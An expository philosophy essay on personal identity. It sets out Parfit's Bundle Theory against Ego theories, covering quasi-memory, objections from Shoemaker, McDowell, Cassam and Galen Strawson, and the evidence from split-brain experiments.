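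A Bundle Theorist needs to say what ties the experiences in a bundle together. This was especially hard for Hume, who held that we find no real bond between a cause and its effect, only a habit of passing from the idea of one to the idea of the other. If he was right, the perceptions in a mind are connected only because some mind associates them, and the unity of that mind is what he was trying to explain. The problem is much less serious for anyone who believes that events really cause other events, whether or not anybody thinks about them.

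### How Parfit ties the bundle

Parfit, who does not share Hume's worry about causation, holds that causal connections group mental events into the long series we call lives. For example, hearing a tune produces a later memory of it, and deciding to write a letter leads to writing it.

Defining a person in terms of memory risks circularity, as Butler had already pointed out about Locke's account. If part of what "remember" means is that someone can remember only her own experiences, then the definition assumes that we already know which experiences are hers. Parfit avoids this with the concept of quasi-memory, which the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker also uses. A person has a quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody did have it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right kind of way. This definition leaves open whether she was the one who had it. The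 Replica on Mars has a quasi-memory of the thought "Snow is falling", whether or not he is the person who had that thought. Parfit thinks the other links in psychological continuity allow similar definitions, so one can describe this continuity without first deciding whose experiences it connects.

Parfit accepts that someone heard the tune and wrote the letter, and denies only that this person exists separately from the brain, the body and the linked events. Nagasena could similarly accept that the king's chariot exists and deny only that it exists separately from its parts.

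### The club that starts again

Parfit shows how this affects questions of identity by comparison with a club that stops meeting and later seems to start again. Suppose the old club's rules explained how members could reconvene it after a break, and the founders of the later club followed them. Then they have revived the old club, and that fact consists in what the rules said and what the founders did. If no rule or custom settles the matter, Parfit thinks the question of whether it is the same club has no answer. In his view, someone who insists that the later club must either be the original or not be it does not understand what clubs are. That person seems to imagine that the club was somewhere during the years without meetings, and either came back or did not.

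Hume would have said that people who call it the same club are making a natural mistake, as the parishioners do with their church. Parfit thinks that ordinary claims about identity are usually true, and that in nearly all actual cases there is an answer to whether someone is the same person. But he denies that the answer ever refers to an extra event. The club example makes this easy to see because we aren't tempted to believe that a club has a soul.

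An Ego Theorist will say that the comparison assumes what it ought to prove. A club has no point of view, so nothing in its case corresponds to a person's fear of not being there when the meetings resume. This objection is fair if the club is treated as an argument by itself, but Parfit also relies on another premise. He holds that once we know everything about someone's brain, body and experiences, there could be a real question left about what will happen to that person only if the person were a separately existing Ego. The club illustrates the position of someone who has already given up Egos, so it will not persuade a reader who still believes in them.

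Shoemaker, who shares Parfit's general view of persons, saw a different weakness in the comparison with clubs. The members of a club could exist if there were no clubs, but experiences do not seem able to exist without persons, because an experience is by its nature somebody's. If experiences depend on persons in this way, it looks circular to explain persons as series of related experiences.

Parfit answers with analogies to games and trees. A move in chess has to be a move in some game. Pushing a piece of wood across a board in an empty room is not a move, and a move in one game could not have been a move in another. Yet the game consists of its moves. A trunk and branches are also essentially those of a particular tree, and the tree consists of them. So a part can depend on a whole for its identity, while the whole depends on its parts for its existence. If thoughts are related to persons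 in this way, it is not contradictory to say that every thought has a thinker and that thinkers consist partly in thoughts.

This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. A critic might still point out that a game of chess needs players, who are not moves. In Parfit's version of the theory, a brain and body fill the players' role. Hume's version has nothing to fill it, since he says that perceptions need nothing to support their existence.

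### Persons that are nothing extra

Bundle Theorists and their allies can reject Egos by identifying persons with bodies, by denying that persons exist, or by saying that persons consist in bodies and experiences. Parfit says that people sometimes adopt the second view in response to arguments against the first. In his example, someone first claims that a nation just is a group of people on some territory. Critics persuade her that the concept of a nation is the concept of something distinct from both the people and the land. Unable to find anything that a nation could be identical to, she decides that there are no nations. Parfit thinks she should have questioned her assumption that a nation must either be the same thing as its people or not exist.

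The identifying view is attractive because it gives every experience an owner whose existence nobody doubts, a human body or, in a variant Nagel defends, an embodied brain. Parfit calls it too simple, and his example of the statue and the bronze suggests one reason. A body can remain after death, but most people would hesitate to say that the person is still there.

Parfit's own constitutive view avoids both results, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about what words mean. Every statement about the Average American means the same as some statistical statement about actual Americans. But a statement about a nation, such as "France declared war", does not mean the same as any list of things that its people said and did, even though the declaration consisted in such things. Parfit thinks that statements about persons are like statements about nations. So showing that "I am worried" can't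 be translated into a sentence about brains and series of experiences does not refute him. He even grants that our concept of a person leaves open whether his view is true.

The view also does not require experiences to be physical. Someone could believe that pains and thoughts are not changes in the brain and still deny that they belong to a soul.

The difference between Parfit's view and the Buddhist view depends on how much importance one gives to conventional truth. Parfit and Siderits agree that there are no Egos. They also agree that the king came in a chariot, that he was right to say so, and that the chariot was nothing more than its assembled parts. But Siderits adds that strictly speaking there was no chariot, which Parfit would not say.

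### Can a bundle think?

Parfit's concession about language does not fully answer Reid's protest that he was something that thinks, not a thought. A series of events takes place, but it does not think or decide. If a person were such a series, no one would ever have thought or decided anything.

For Parfit, a person consists partly in a series but is not identical to it, so the objection does not apply to him directly. A thing can do what its ingredients cannot. A football team can win a match although no single player can, and the team is not a separate entity over and above its players. A critic can reply that we understand how a team wins because we can see what the players do, whereas thoughts do nothing comparable. On this view, thoughts do not themselves think, and a thing that contains thoughts does not thereby think them, any more than a diary does. The answer has to be that a person's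 ingredients also include a brain, and a physicalist can say that someone's thinking a thought consists in what her brain is doing. The objection is therefore much more damaging to a pure bundle of perceptions like Hume's than to Parfit's mixed one.

Action raises a further problem. Someone who easily thinks of his sensations as things that happen may still feel that he himself steps in when he makes a decision. Parfit says that this objection has considerable force, but replies that a decision seems to be something other than an event only while we are making it. When we look back on our past decisions, or think about other people's, they are clearly events, so the contrary impression may be an illusion of perspective. This is plausible, but Reid could agree that decisions are events and still insist that each one is the event of somebody's deciding. Whether a Bundle Theorist can explain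 that "somebody" depends on whether experiences and acts need an owner in more than a grammatical sense.

Coseru also describes Trenton Merricks's argument that thinkers are more than their parts. Merricks does not believe that statues exist, because their atoms by themselves already cause whatever the statues seem to cause, such as a broken window. He thinks human beings are different because they are conscious, and the arrangement of their atoms does not determine whether they are. He imagines a woman who accidentally cuts off a finger. The atoms that compose her afterwards were already there just before the accident, arranged in the same way. If that arrangement were enough for consciousness, there would have been two conscious beings before the accident, the whole woman and the woman minus that finger. Merricks finds this unacceptable and concludes that the arrangement is not enough.

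Siderits accepts that the case for irreducible persons would be strong if persons had causal powers of their own, but he doubts that they do. A Bundle Theorist can also question the counting, because the woman and the slightly smaller object share one brain and one series of experiences. If we count consciousness by series, there was only ever one, so there is no second one to explain away.

### Parfit's changing view of what we are

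Merricks's puzzle about overlapping thinkers resembles one that troubled Parfit for years. If a person consists in a brain, a body and a psychologically continuous series of experiences, she seems to be distinct from the human animal located where she is. The animal began as an embryo with no psychology, and it could survive in a permanent coma. But it has a working brain, so it should be able to think. Animalists, who hold that each of us simply is a human animal, object that on Parfit's view every thought has two thinkers.

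Parfit's response changed over time. Suikkanen notes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit briefly adopted animalism in the 1990s. In his 1999 paper, Parfit no longer defended the view that personal identity consists purely in unique psychological continuity. He thought it acceptable to say that we are essentially human beings, and that "person" describes a phase in our existence, as "child" does. On that view, each of us existed before becoming a person and might continue to exist after ceasing to be one. He thought little depended on this, because he held that identity is not what matters, and that we have most of our special moral status only while we are persons.

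By 2012 Parfit had a different answer. He argued that each of us is the conscious, thinking and controlling part of a human animal, and so is not a human being. An animal sneezes by having a nose that sneezes, and we don't find it a problem that both can be said to sneeze. In the same way, an animal thinks by having a part that thinks, and that part is the person. Parfit imagines surgeons attaching his head to the rest of Bernard Williams's body. Friends who talked to the patient would believe they were talking to Parfit, and seeing Williams's body under the blankets would not change their minds. He also cites the real case of Nancy Cruzan, whose body survived for seven years after the upper part of her brain had stopped working. Her parents' inscription on her gravestone gives 1983 as the year she departed and 1990 as the year she was at peace.

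On this view, one thing in each of us does the thinking, but it is not an Ego, because it does not exist separately. Parfit suggests that the thinking part is related to the upper brain roughly as an animal is related to its whole body, so he could still say that this part consists in physical and mental facts. He did give up the idea that the person and the animal are two thinkers of equal standing.

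The animalist Eric Olson replied in *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015) that the new view has metaphysical problems and is inconsistent with any psychological-continuity account of identity, including Parfit's. The new view and such an account might conflict if a disease wiped out all of someone's memories and character, and the same upper brain then began to support a new mental life. Psychological continuity would have ended, but a part of an animal would normally survive a change like that, as a stomach survives a change of diet. Parfit could say that the thinking part is distinct from the brain tissue and ceases to exist when the psychology does. But then it is hard to explain why the tissue does not also think, and if it does, there is again an extra thinker.

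### How different the two theories are

Ego Theorists and Bundle Theorists may be describing the same facts in different words. Each side introduces something mainly to unify experiences, whether a subject, a set of relations or a single state of awareness, and both may have little to say about what else it does.

Parfit's 1999 paper gives an example of a harmless difference of this sort. We think of a river as a thing that lasts, but we could instead think of a continuous flowing of water. A river can freeze or break its banks, whereas a flowing can only include a freezing or a breaking of banks. People who used only the concept of a flowing would not be wrong about anything in the landscape.

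If "subject" means no more than this, then the Ego Theory and the Bundle Theory are compatible. Parfit need not reject the claim that every experience has a subject, provided that the subject could not differ unless something about the brain, body or experiences differed. Historical Ego Theorists claimed more. Descartes thought that he could exist without a body, and Swinburne thinks that a patient might or might not survive an operation even if every fact about his atoms and the resulting mental life were the same either way. Nobody can restate those claims as claims about a series of experiences, just as nobody could believe that the Thames had been secretly replaced by another river with the same water, banks and course.

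## Whether experiences need someone who has them

The Bundle Theory explains a person partly by experiences and the relations among them. This explanation would be circular if nobody could describe the experiences or the relations without mentioning the person. A more serious problem would arise if an experience could exist only as a state of some further thing, because that thing would then be more basic than the bundle. Philosophers have raised both objections, and the oldest of them is about memory.

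### Memory without identity

On one reading, Butler's charge that memory presupposes identity depends on the rule that people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit drops this rule in his concept of quasi-memory but keeps the causal link to the original experience. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) explains that a person who claims to remember an event implies that they were aware of it at the time, whereas a person who claims to quasi-remember it implies only that someone was.

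In actual life, the person who remembers an experience is always the person who had it, so Parfit invents a case in which they are different people. Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes up, she seems to remember looking across water at a white church. She has never been to Italy, but she recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice, and she knows that Paul often goes there. She also seems to remember a flash of lightning that forked and struck both the bell-tower and the red funnel of a passing tug-boat. Paul remembers the same thing and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion and that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul.

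Parfit is willing to grant that Jane's memory is still partly false, since she seems to remember herself seeing the lightning. If she seems to remember a child running towards her, she does figure in the scene. But he thinks she can drop the belief that she was the one there and accept the rest of the memory. Sometimes this will be easy, as when she seems to remember shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. At other times she may clearly remember hearing a tune but be unable to work out whether she or Paul heard it.

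Her uncertainty about the tune is very unlike ordinary memory. In Shoemaker's example, someone remembers John shouting that President Johnson should be impeached. His memory could be accurate even if the man who shouted was John's double. But if he remembers shouting it himself, and his memory of the incident is full and accurate, he can't be wrong about who shouted. Shoemaker noticed that this protection from error depends on whether quasi-memory is possible. If it is, someone could sensibly ask whether a remembered experience was his own, and look for evidence. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, accepts that a quasi-memory of doing something entitles a person to conclude only that somebody did it.

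Bernecker answers Butler more directly in *Further thoughts on memory*, arguing that memory presupposes identity only when its content refers to the person remembering. But the case of Jane seems enough to answer the charge of circularity, because we can understand how her apparent memory is connected to an experience in Venice without supposing that she had that experience. We did, however, identify the experience as Paul's, so a critic can accept quasi-memory and still say that every description of an experience has to mention an owner.

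### "Thinking is going on"

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought that Descartes had already claimed too much when he said "I think". In Lichtenberg's view, Descartes should have said "it thinks", just as we say "it thunders" without meaning that some thing does the thundering.

Parfit adopts a moderate version of this criticism. He thinks Descartes could be sure that "I am thinking" was true, and that he was therefore a thinker, because we ascribe thoughts to thinkers. But Descartes could not conclude from this that he had to be either a body or an immaterial substance, since a thinker might instead consist in a body and a series of experiences.

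Bernard Williams objected that Lichtenberg's way of talking works for one thought but fails for several. Suppose there are two reports, "It is thought: the last train leaves at ten" and "It is thought: it is now five to ten". Someone has a reason to run for the station if both thoughts occur in the same mind, but perhaps nobody does if they occur in the minds of two strangers. The reports don't show which is the case. Williams considered adding a place, as in "It is thought at place A", but the place would be only a figure of speech. He found it natural to conclude that the report must name a person, which turns it into "A thinks", the kind of statement Descartes started with.

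Parfit replies in *Reasons and Persons* that other phrases can replace the name. One assigns the thought to the life that currently depends on body A. Another refers to the life that contains the thinking of the thought the sentence expresses. If both thoughts about the train occur in the life that depends on body A, there is a reason for that body to start running. We can say this without claiming that the body, or anything else, is the thinker.

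Parfit uses "life" to mean only a psychologically continuous series of events, so the word does not reintroduce the person. Quasi-memory and similar concepts let him describe this series without naming an owner. Impersonal reports will still mention persons when the thoughts are about persons, as in "It is thought: I am late". Williams himself pointed out that such a report includes "I" only in what is thought, and does not ascribe the thought to anyone.

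The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson raised the related difficulty that we can generally refer to a particular experience only as the experience of some identified person. A. J. Ayer answered that we identify persons by their bodies, so we could identify an experience as one that depends on a certain body, without mentioning the person. Ayer seems right about how we pick experiences out. But Strawson also believed that an experience's identity depends partly on who has it, so no headache of mine could have been yours.

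Parfit uses an imaginary operation to challenge the view that the identity of an experience depends on who has it. Surgeons divide his brain and send the halves to two hospitals. Hospital A transplants one half into a new body, and someone wakes up with a headache. In one version of the story, Hospital B destroys the other half, and on many views about identity, the person in Hospital A is Parfit. In the other version, Hospital B also carries out a successful transplant. The same views now imply that the person in Hospital A is someone new, because there are two equally good candidates and Parfit cannot be both. Yet the hospitals are not in contact, and everything inside Hospital A is the same in both versions. If the identity of an experience depends on who has it, then which headache occurs in Hospital A depends on what surgeons do in Hospital B. Parfit finds it easier to believe that the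 very same headache could have belonged to either of two people.

A follower of Strawson could insist that it would be a different headache. Parfit answers that "same" has two senses here. Suppose you had bought the Queen's horse just before it won the Derby. The victory would have been the same in one sense, because the same horse would have won in the same way, but different in another, because it would have been yours. Parfit is willing to accept that experiences depend on their owners in the second sense, as long as we can also think of them in the first.

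Parfit admits that the argument will not persuade an Ego Theorist, who can say that a different Ego wakes up in Hospital A in each version, which would be a real difference inside the hospital. He aims it at people who no longer believe in Egos but still think that experiences depend on their owners.

### How a dent depends on a surface

Shoemaker agrees with Parfit that persons are not separately existing entities, but he thinks Parfit treats experiences too much like bricks, which can exist without ever being part of a building. Shoemaker says an experience is always an experiencing, and involves a subject as intimately as the bending of a branch involves the branch.

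The claim that experiences need someone who has them is appealing partly because of grammar, since the word "seeing" suggests someone who sees. But "thundering" equally suggests something that thunders, which Parfit takes as a sign that grammar alone cannot settle whether the claim is true.

Shoemaker's comparison of experiences to dents is a more serious objection. A dent cannot exist without a surface, and a dent in one surface could not have been a dent in another. Philosophers call this adjectival dependence. A tree depends on its cells in a different way, because it is made of them. If experiences are like dents, explaining a subject by starting with its experiences seems as hopeless as explaining a car door by starting with its dents.

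Parfit uses chess moves and tree trunks to show that a part can depend on the whole it helps to make up. He also doubts that experiences are much like dents. We can see that a dent is a feature of a surface, and perhaps we cannot even think of a dent without thinking of a surface. But a person in pain does not observe that the pain is a change in some subject, and a scientist who observed the corresponding change in the brain would not be observing it as a pain. People can apparently think about pain without any view about what it is a state of. Parfit suggests that the comparison with dents would be close if we were Cartesian Egos whose whole nature was to think, but Shoemaker does not believe that we are.

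A dent in the roof of a truck could not have been a dent in a different piece of metal. But if the manufacturer had used that piece of metal, already dented, to build another truck, the same dent would have been in the other truck. So the dent may depend on the metal and not on the truck, even though we would normally call the truck its owner. Parfit thinks an experience might similarly depend on a particular group of brain cells, and not on the person whose cells they are.

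This also weakens a more general argument that experiences need subjects, which starts from the principle that every event is a change in some substance. The principle is doubtful. Peter Strawson remarked that there can be a flash or a bang without anything that flashed or banged, and modern physics includes fields as well as particles. But if the principle is true, a physicalist can say that each experience is a change in a brain. Even a dualist need not conclude that the substance is a person. Nagel once speculated that it might be a single mental medium that pervades the universe.

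Shoemaker has a better argument, which does not depend on comparisons. He holds that an event is a thought only because of its role in a larger system of mental states that depends on a lasting body. For instance, the thought that the bank has closed could hardly be about a bank without connections to other thoughts about money and buildings. On Shoemaker's view, such a system is a thinker, so there could not be a thought without a thinker.

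Parfit accepts that, if this is sound, "every thought has a thinker" is more than a truth about how we talk. But he questions how much of the system has to belong to the thinker. Suppose a machine makes a Replica of him, which wakes up, has one thought and dies. The Replica's brain is just like Parfit's, so it could presumably have any thought that Parfit could have. But its entire mental life would be one thought, and the other thoughts that gave that thought meaning would have occurred in Parfit's life.

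Shoemaker's argument does not favour the Ego Theory, whether or not he is right about the Replica. In his argument, the thinker is a system of related states that depends on a body, and a Bundle Theorist already believes that such systems exist.

### Beings without the concept of a person

The philosopher John McDowell objects that we cannot understand the flow of experience unless we already think of it as somebody's. He doubts that anyone can conceive of thinking as something that happens without a subject, like a state of the weather. If he is right, a theory that builds the idea of a person out of experiences relies on that idea from the start. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) treats this as a revival of Butler's objection and criticises it.

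In 1984 Parfit claimed that a complete description of reality need not mention persons. By 1999 he thought this "was a mistake", partly because of Cassam's objection about the thoughts people have about themselves. He also saw that whether a description is complete depends partly on its purpose.

In place of the old claim, Parfit describes imaginary beings who are as much like us as possible, except that they have no concept of a person or a subject. They know about bodies, including their own, and they name each sequence of thoughts, experiences and acts that is connected with one body. Where we would say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. One of them says "This included a seeing of the fire" instead of "I saw the fire", and "Anger has arisen here" instead of "I am angry". A mountaineer among them, looking at a dangerous ridge, wonders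 whether this should include a crossing of it.

Parfit now claims that these beings' way of thinking would be metaphysically no worse than ours. Cassam's objection does not apply to them, because they have no thoughts about persons to report. If we met them, we could teach them what a person is by starting from things they already understood. McDowell doubts that anyone could do this.

McDowell replied that even if the story makes sense, the beings would be "egregiously wrong" about experiences, since experiences are episodes in the lives of subjects. Parfit agrees that experiences are such episodes and that the beings would themselves be subjects. But he points out that the beings don't believe anything false and have just failed to notice a truth, like people who have the concept of a flowing of water but not the concept of a river.

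Cassam has another argument against such beings, which derives from Kant and resembles earlier arguments by Peter Strawson and Shoemaker. Someone who remembers many views of a city can combine them into a picture of it only if there is some limit on where they could have come from. Otherwise she couldn't tell whether a tower had disappeared or she was remembering a view from another street. For us, the limit is that all the views we remember lie along one continuous route through space and time. Cassam concludes that knowing about an objective world requires being aware of oneself as the lasting observer who took that route.

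The argument seems to require the route, but not the observer's awareness of being an observer. Parfit says the beings would only need to know that all the views they remember together occurred in a sequence connected with a single body. They could then work out where the tower was without thinking "I saw it". Behrendt (2003), in *The new neo-Kantian and reductionist debate*, nevertheless thinks the dispute with Cassam is open. She argues that Parfit has restated the claim he seemed to abandon, that he still needs it, and that it conflicts with Cassam's view.

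She has a point about the restatement, since both claims say that one can leave out persons without leaving out anything fundamental. But the new version avoids the objection that defeated the old one, and it seems enough to answer the charge of circularity. The beings' way of talking is not obviously contradictory, and we sometimes talk like this ourselves. Parfit imagines, for example, a diarist who writes "Despair again this morning". If the beings' word "this" really meant the same as our word "I", as someone might object, then they would understand experience as we do, and McDowell could not complain that their understanding was inadequate.

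Even if McDowell is right that nobody could understand experience without the concept of a person, it would not follow that experiences are less basic than persons. Peter Strawson argued that nobody could have the concept of a subatomic particle without first having concepts of ordinary objects, such as tables, yet tables are made of particles. People may have to learn about a thing before they can learn about what it depends on. McDowell would need to show that the connection between the concepts of experience and person reflects the nature of experience, as the connection between "dent" and "surface" reflects the nature of dents.

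The new claim cannot show that there are no Egos. If each of us were an Ego, the imaginary beings would not know the most important fact about themselves, however well they managed without knowing it. Parfit recognises this and relies on his other arguments to reject Egos.

### Subjects that last a moment

The British philosopher Galen Strawson believes as firmly as any Ego Theorist that every experience has a subject. In *Radical self-awareness*, he argues that pain is a feeling, and that there cannot be a feeling without something that feels it. He thinks this is true whatever the subject turns out to be. But if the existence of an experience is all we need to know that there is a subject, we can't assume anything about the subject that the experience doesn't guarantee, including that it lasts.

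He asks the reader to imagine that the brain activity that makes up her present experience is the only thing in the universe. There would still be an experience, and so a subject, but the subject would have no body and no past, and the rest of the brain would be missing.

Strawson calls a subject thin if it exists only while it is having an experience. His book *Selves* contrasts this with two more familiar ideas of the subject, as the whole human being or as some lasting inner thing. Unlike a thin subject, both could survive a dreamless sleep. When experience resumes after a break, a new thin subject begins.

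The definition of a thin subject does not require it to be short-lived. Strawson counts Descartes's soul as a thin subject, because Descartes thought that a mind could not exist without thinking. Descartes also thought that the mind never stops thinking, so his thin subject might live for ever. Strawson, a materialist, believes that consciousness has gaps and that experience has the unity of a single thing only over very short periods. According to *The I in Me*, a review by Nagel in the London Review of Books, this means that a self need not outlast the lived present, which is less than a second long. If so, even in ordinary life, the subject that thinks "Snow is falling" may no longer exist when another subject thinks "So it must be cold".

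It would be odd to say that a thin subject knows French or algebra, since it exists so briefly and people know these things even while thinking about something else. Strawson is prepared to accept that thin subjects have no such knowledge. Nagel explains that Strawson attributes it to the human being, whose brain persists.

In *Selves*, a review of Strawson's book, Shoemaker agrees that every experience must have a subject, but sees no reason to think that the subject exists only while it is having experiences. A man must be married to be a husband, but he existed before the wedding. "Thin subject" might similarly describe an ordinary person while he is conscious. Strawson has an imaginary critic in the book compare thin subjects to "thin eaters", which exist only while they are eating.

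Shoemaker seems right that a definition cannot prove that short-lived subjects are things in their own right. But an Ego Theorist who argues that experiences need a subject has the same problem. The claim that every experience has a subject is equally true whether the subjects are human beings, immortal souls or a rapid succession of thin selves. To establish a lasting Ego, the Ego Theorist needs a further reason to think that the subject of this morning's headache is also the subject of a fall in childhood, and that being the same subject does not consist in facts about a body and a series of experiences.

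Introspection is unlikely to give us a reason to think that experiences need someone who has them. Strawson reports that he can remember, from the inside, falling out of a punt, without any sense that the self he is now aware of was there. Shoemaker finds this hard to believe, and Nagel says he doesn't understand what it would be like to live that way. Most people probably agree with Shoemaker and Nagel. But in Parfit's example, Jane, who has a copy of Paul's memory, could feel just as strongly that she saw the lightning in Venice, although Paul was the one who saw it.

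Nagel also suggests that Strawson has described a world in which there are no selves, only human beings who have a changing series of experiences. Strawson would reject this description, because he thinks thin subjects are as real as anything else. But he also argues that each one is identical to the experience it has. If so, a Bundle Theorist who lists all the experiences in a life has also listed all its thin subjects.

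## What split-brain patients show about the unity of consciousness

Ego Theorists claim that experiences go together because one subject has them. This is hard to test in ordinary life, where a person who has two experiences at once is also aware of them together. A test would need someone who has both without being aware of them together, and Parfit thinks surgeons have produced such people by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

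People argued about split-brain surgery before anyone performed it. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter, 2018) describes a nineteenth-century argument for the soul. According to this argument, the brain has two similar hemispheres, so if the mind were the brain, each of us would have two minds. Each of us has only one, so the mind is not the brain. One materialist, Wigan, replied in 1844 that each of us does have two minds. Most other materialists replied that the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the hemispheres, makes the brain a single thing.

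The German psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one soul into two, as cutting a worm makes two worms. The British psychologist William McDougall, an opponent of materialism, predicted that his own consciousness would stay whole. He thought this result would be the best possible proof of something like a soul, so he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, but nobody performed the operation.

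### The operation and the tests

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. A seizure usually starts in one hemisphere and spreads to the other, and a patient may stay conscious if it does not reach the second hemisphere. The neurologist who examined the first series of patients, around 1940, found almost no effect on their abilities. One neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. Schechter thinks that the surgeon probably left some fibres uncut and that the usual clinical tests were the wrong ones.

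Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers found better tests by experimenting on animals. They cut both the corpus callosum and the place where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent information to only one hemisphere. An animal could then learn to choose an O over an X with only one eye open, and an X over an O with only the other open, and the two lessons didn't interfere with each other.

In 1962 Bill Jenkins became the first of a new series of human patients. A psychologist asked him to copy patterns with coloured blocks, using both hands as the test required, and he scored zero. Joseph Bogen, a colleague of the surgeon, persuaded the psychologist to let Jenkins try one hand at a time. Jenkins did well with his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls.

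Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga designed tests that reach one hemisphere at a time. When a patient looks at the centre of a screen, whatever appears on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In one of Sperry's tests, a dollar sign appears on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient says he saw a question mark, and nothing on the left. He then closes his eyes and uses his left hand to draw what he saw. He draws a dollar sign, but if someone asks him what he has drawn, he says it was a question mark. He corrects himself when he opens his eyes.

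Outside the laboratory, these patients seem ordinary. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers on several sides of the debate, says that patients report feeling unchanged after the operation, although nobody has studied their daily lives in much detail. Some complain about the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt they are trying to button.

We can explain the dollar-sign test cautiously, by tracing how information travels from the screen through each hemisphere to a hand or the mouth. We can also say that the right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and the left was surprised by the drawing, but philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true. Schechter's blog post *The split-brain phenomenon* compares the tests to sending someone a series of messages. If each reply showed an understanding of only one message, never of what several messages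 meant together, we would suspect that different agents were answering.

### Parfit's red and blue screen

Parfit simplifies these experiments into an imaginary one. A patient looks at the centre of a wide screen whose left half is red and whose right half is blue. Each half shows the words "How many colours can you see?" in a darker shade. The patient writes "Only one" with both hands. The words then change to "Which is the only colour that you can see?" He writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other.

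Parfit concludes that the patient sees both colours but is not aware of seeing them together, because the patient has two streams of consciousness, one that includes seeing red and another that includes seeing blue. Some people object that the right hemisphere is not conscious, so there is only one stream. Parfit replies that patients who have lost the left hemisphere can still respond as the right hemisphere does in these tests, and nobody thinks they are automatons. He adds that the right hemisphere typically has the language ability of a three-year-old, and three-year-olds are conscious.

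He builds an argument against the Ego Theory on this case:

1. The patient has two streams of consciousness at the same time. In one, he is aware of seeing only red and of moving one hand. In the other, he is aware of seeing only blue and of moving the other hand.
2. There is only one person here, and he is having all of these experiences.
3. If experiences were unified because one person was having them, all of these experiences would be unified, and there would be only one stream. So this cannot be what unifies the experiences within each stream.
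4. An Ego Theorist must therefore distinguish subjects of experiences from persons, and say that this one person's life involves two subjects, one for each stream.
5. It was easy to believe in subjects when "subject" just meant "person". It is much harder to believe in subjects that are not persons.
6. We can explain the unity of each stream without them. There is one state of awareness of both seeing red and moving one hand, and another of both seeing blue and moving the other hand.

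Parfit thinks his explanation adds nothing unfamiliar, because any full description of the case would have to mention these two states of awareness. He calls the two Egos "idle cogs" and regards this as a strong argument against the Ego Theory, but not a refutation.

An Ego Theorist could avoid the fourth step by rejecting the second. If there are two persons in the patient's body, each with an Ego, then every Ego is a person. But we could then ask whether the operation created a second person or there had been two all along. If it created one, we could also ask which of the two had grown up in that body, since both would seem to remember the same childhood. Swinburne, who accepts that there are facts about persons that nobody can discover, might not mind leaving these questions unanswered. Most people would find it harder to believe that the operation had created a second person without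 anyone noticing.

### Whether a state of awareness explains anything

Parfit says that seeing red goes together with moving a hand because there is a single state of awareness of both. This can seem to restate what it is supposed to explain. It also doesn't explain why a split-brain patient has two such states when the rest of us have one.

A critic might add that a state of awareness is itself a mental event, so if the seeing and the moving need something to unify them, this third event seems to need something to unify it with them. Parfit's comparison with remembering the strokes of a bell suggests an answer. The memory needs no further link to each stroke, because the strokes are what it is about. A state of awareness could also be one experience with a complex content. This stops the regress, but it makes the explanation look even more like a description of unity.

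The Ego Theorist is in a similar position. He can ordinarily count Egos by counting persons, but in the split-brain patient's case he has to count streams of consciousness, because he has no other reason to say there are two Egos. He therefore has to know which experiences are unified before he can say how many Egos there are. So Parfit seems right that positing two Egos explains nothing in this case, even if his own states of awareness explain little either.

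The operation suggests a better explanation. Information about each half of the screen could reach both hemispheres before the surgery, but most of it could reach only one afterwards. This change in causal connections explains why some of the patient's experiences are unified and others are not, without appealing to an owner. It doesn't explain why a causal connection in the brain should affect how things feel. But an appeal to an Ego doesn't explain this either, since an Ego Theorist must also say why cutting nerve fibres would divide one Ego's experiences or add a second Ego.

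### A soul that cannot reach its own thoughts

Believers in souls can reply that there is still only one subject, which has lost some access to its own thoughts. Most of them agree that a soul depends on a brain to remember, perceive and speak. A woman who cannot recall a name because of a head injury may still know it. Similarly, cutting the corpus callosum might prevent a soul from combining two experiences that it has at the same time. One soul would see both red and blue, but could not compare them or report them together.

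This reply shows that the experiments do not disprove a single soul. But the comparison with forgetting is imperfect, because the woman is not conscious of the forgotten name, whereas the patient is supposed to be conscious of both red and blue. If one soul can have two conscious experiences at once without being aware of them together, belonging to one soul is not enough to unify experiences. A believer in souls would need something else to explain why seeing red goes together with moving one hand. The obvious explanation is the connections within a hemisphere, but a Bundle Theorist can also give that explanation.

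The patient's answers in Parfit's story also weaken Descartes's argument that the mind must be indivisible because he could find no parts in himself. The patient writes "Only one" with each hand. Like Descartes, he finds no division in his experience, because neither stream of consciousness includes the experiences in the other.

A believer in souls could instead claim that the patient's consciousness remains whole and that the operation affects only what he can compare or report. In that case, McDougall would have won his bet. Some recent experiments seem to support a similar conclusion, although the researchers do not appeal to souls.

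### The case for one perceiver

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes the five experiments, in which the patients had to locate, identify or compare shapes and pictures on a screen. They could not compare items on opposite sides of the screen, which matches older findings. But they could locate an item on either side and recognise it well above chance, whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand.

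The side on which an item appeared did matter. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient matched pictures with each other much better on the left, and pictures with words much better on the right, whichever way he responded. Pinto and colleagues also asked patients to rate their confidence, to check that they were not just guessing from unconscious information. How patients responded made no difference on trials where their confidence was high. The researchers concluded that the operation splits perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

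If Parfit's imaginary patient performed like this, he could presumably name either colour with either hand, but might not be able to tell whether the two colours were the same.

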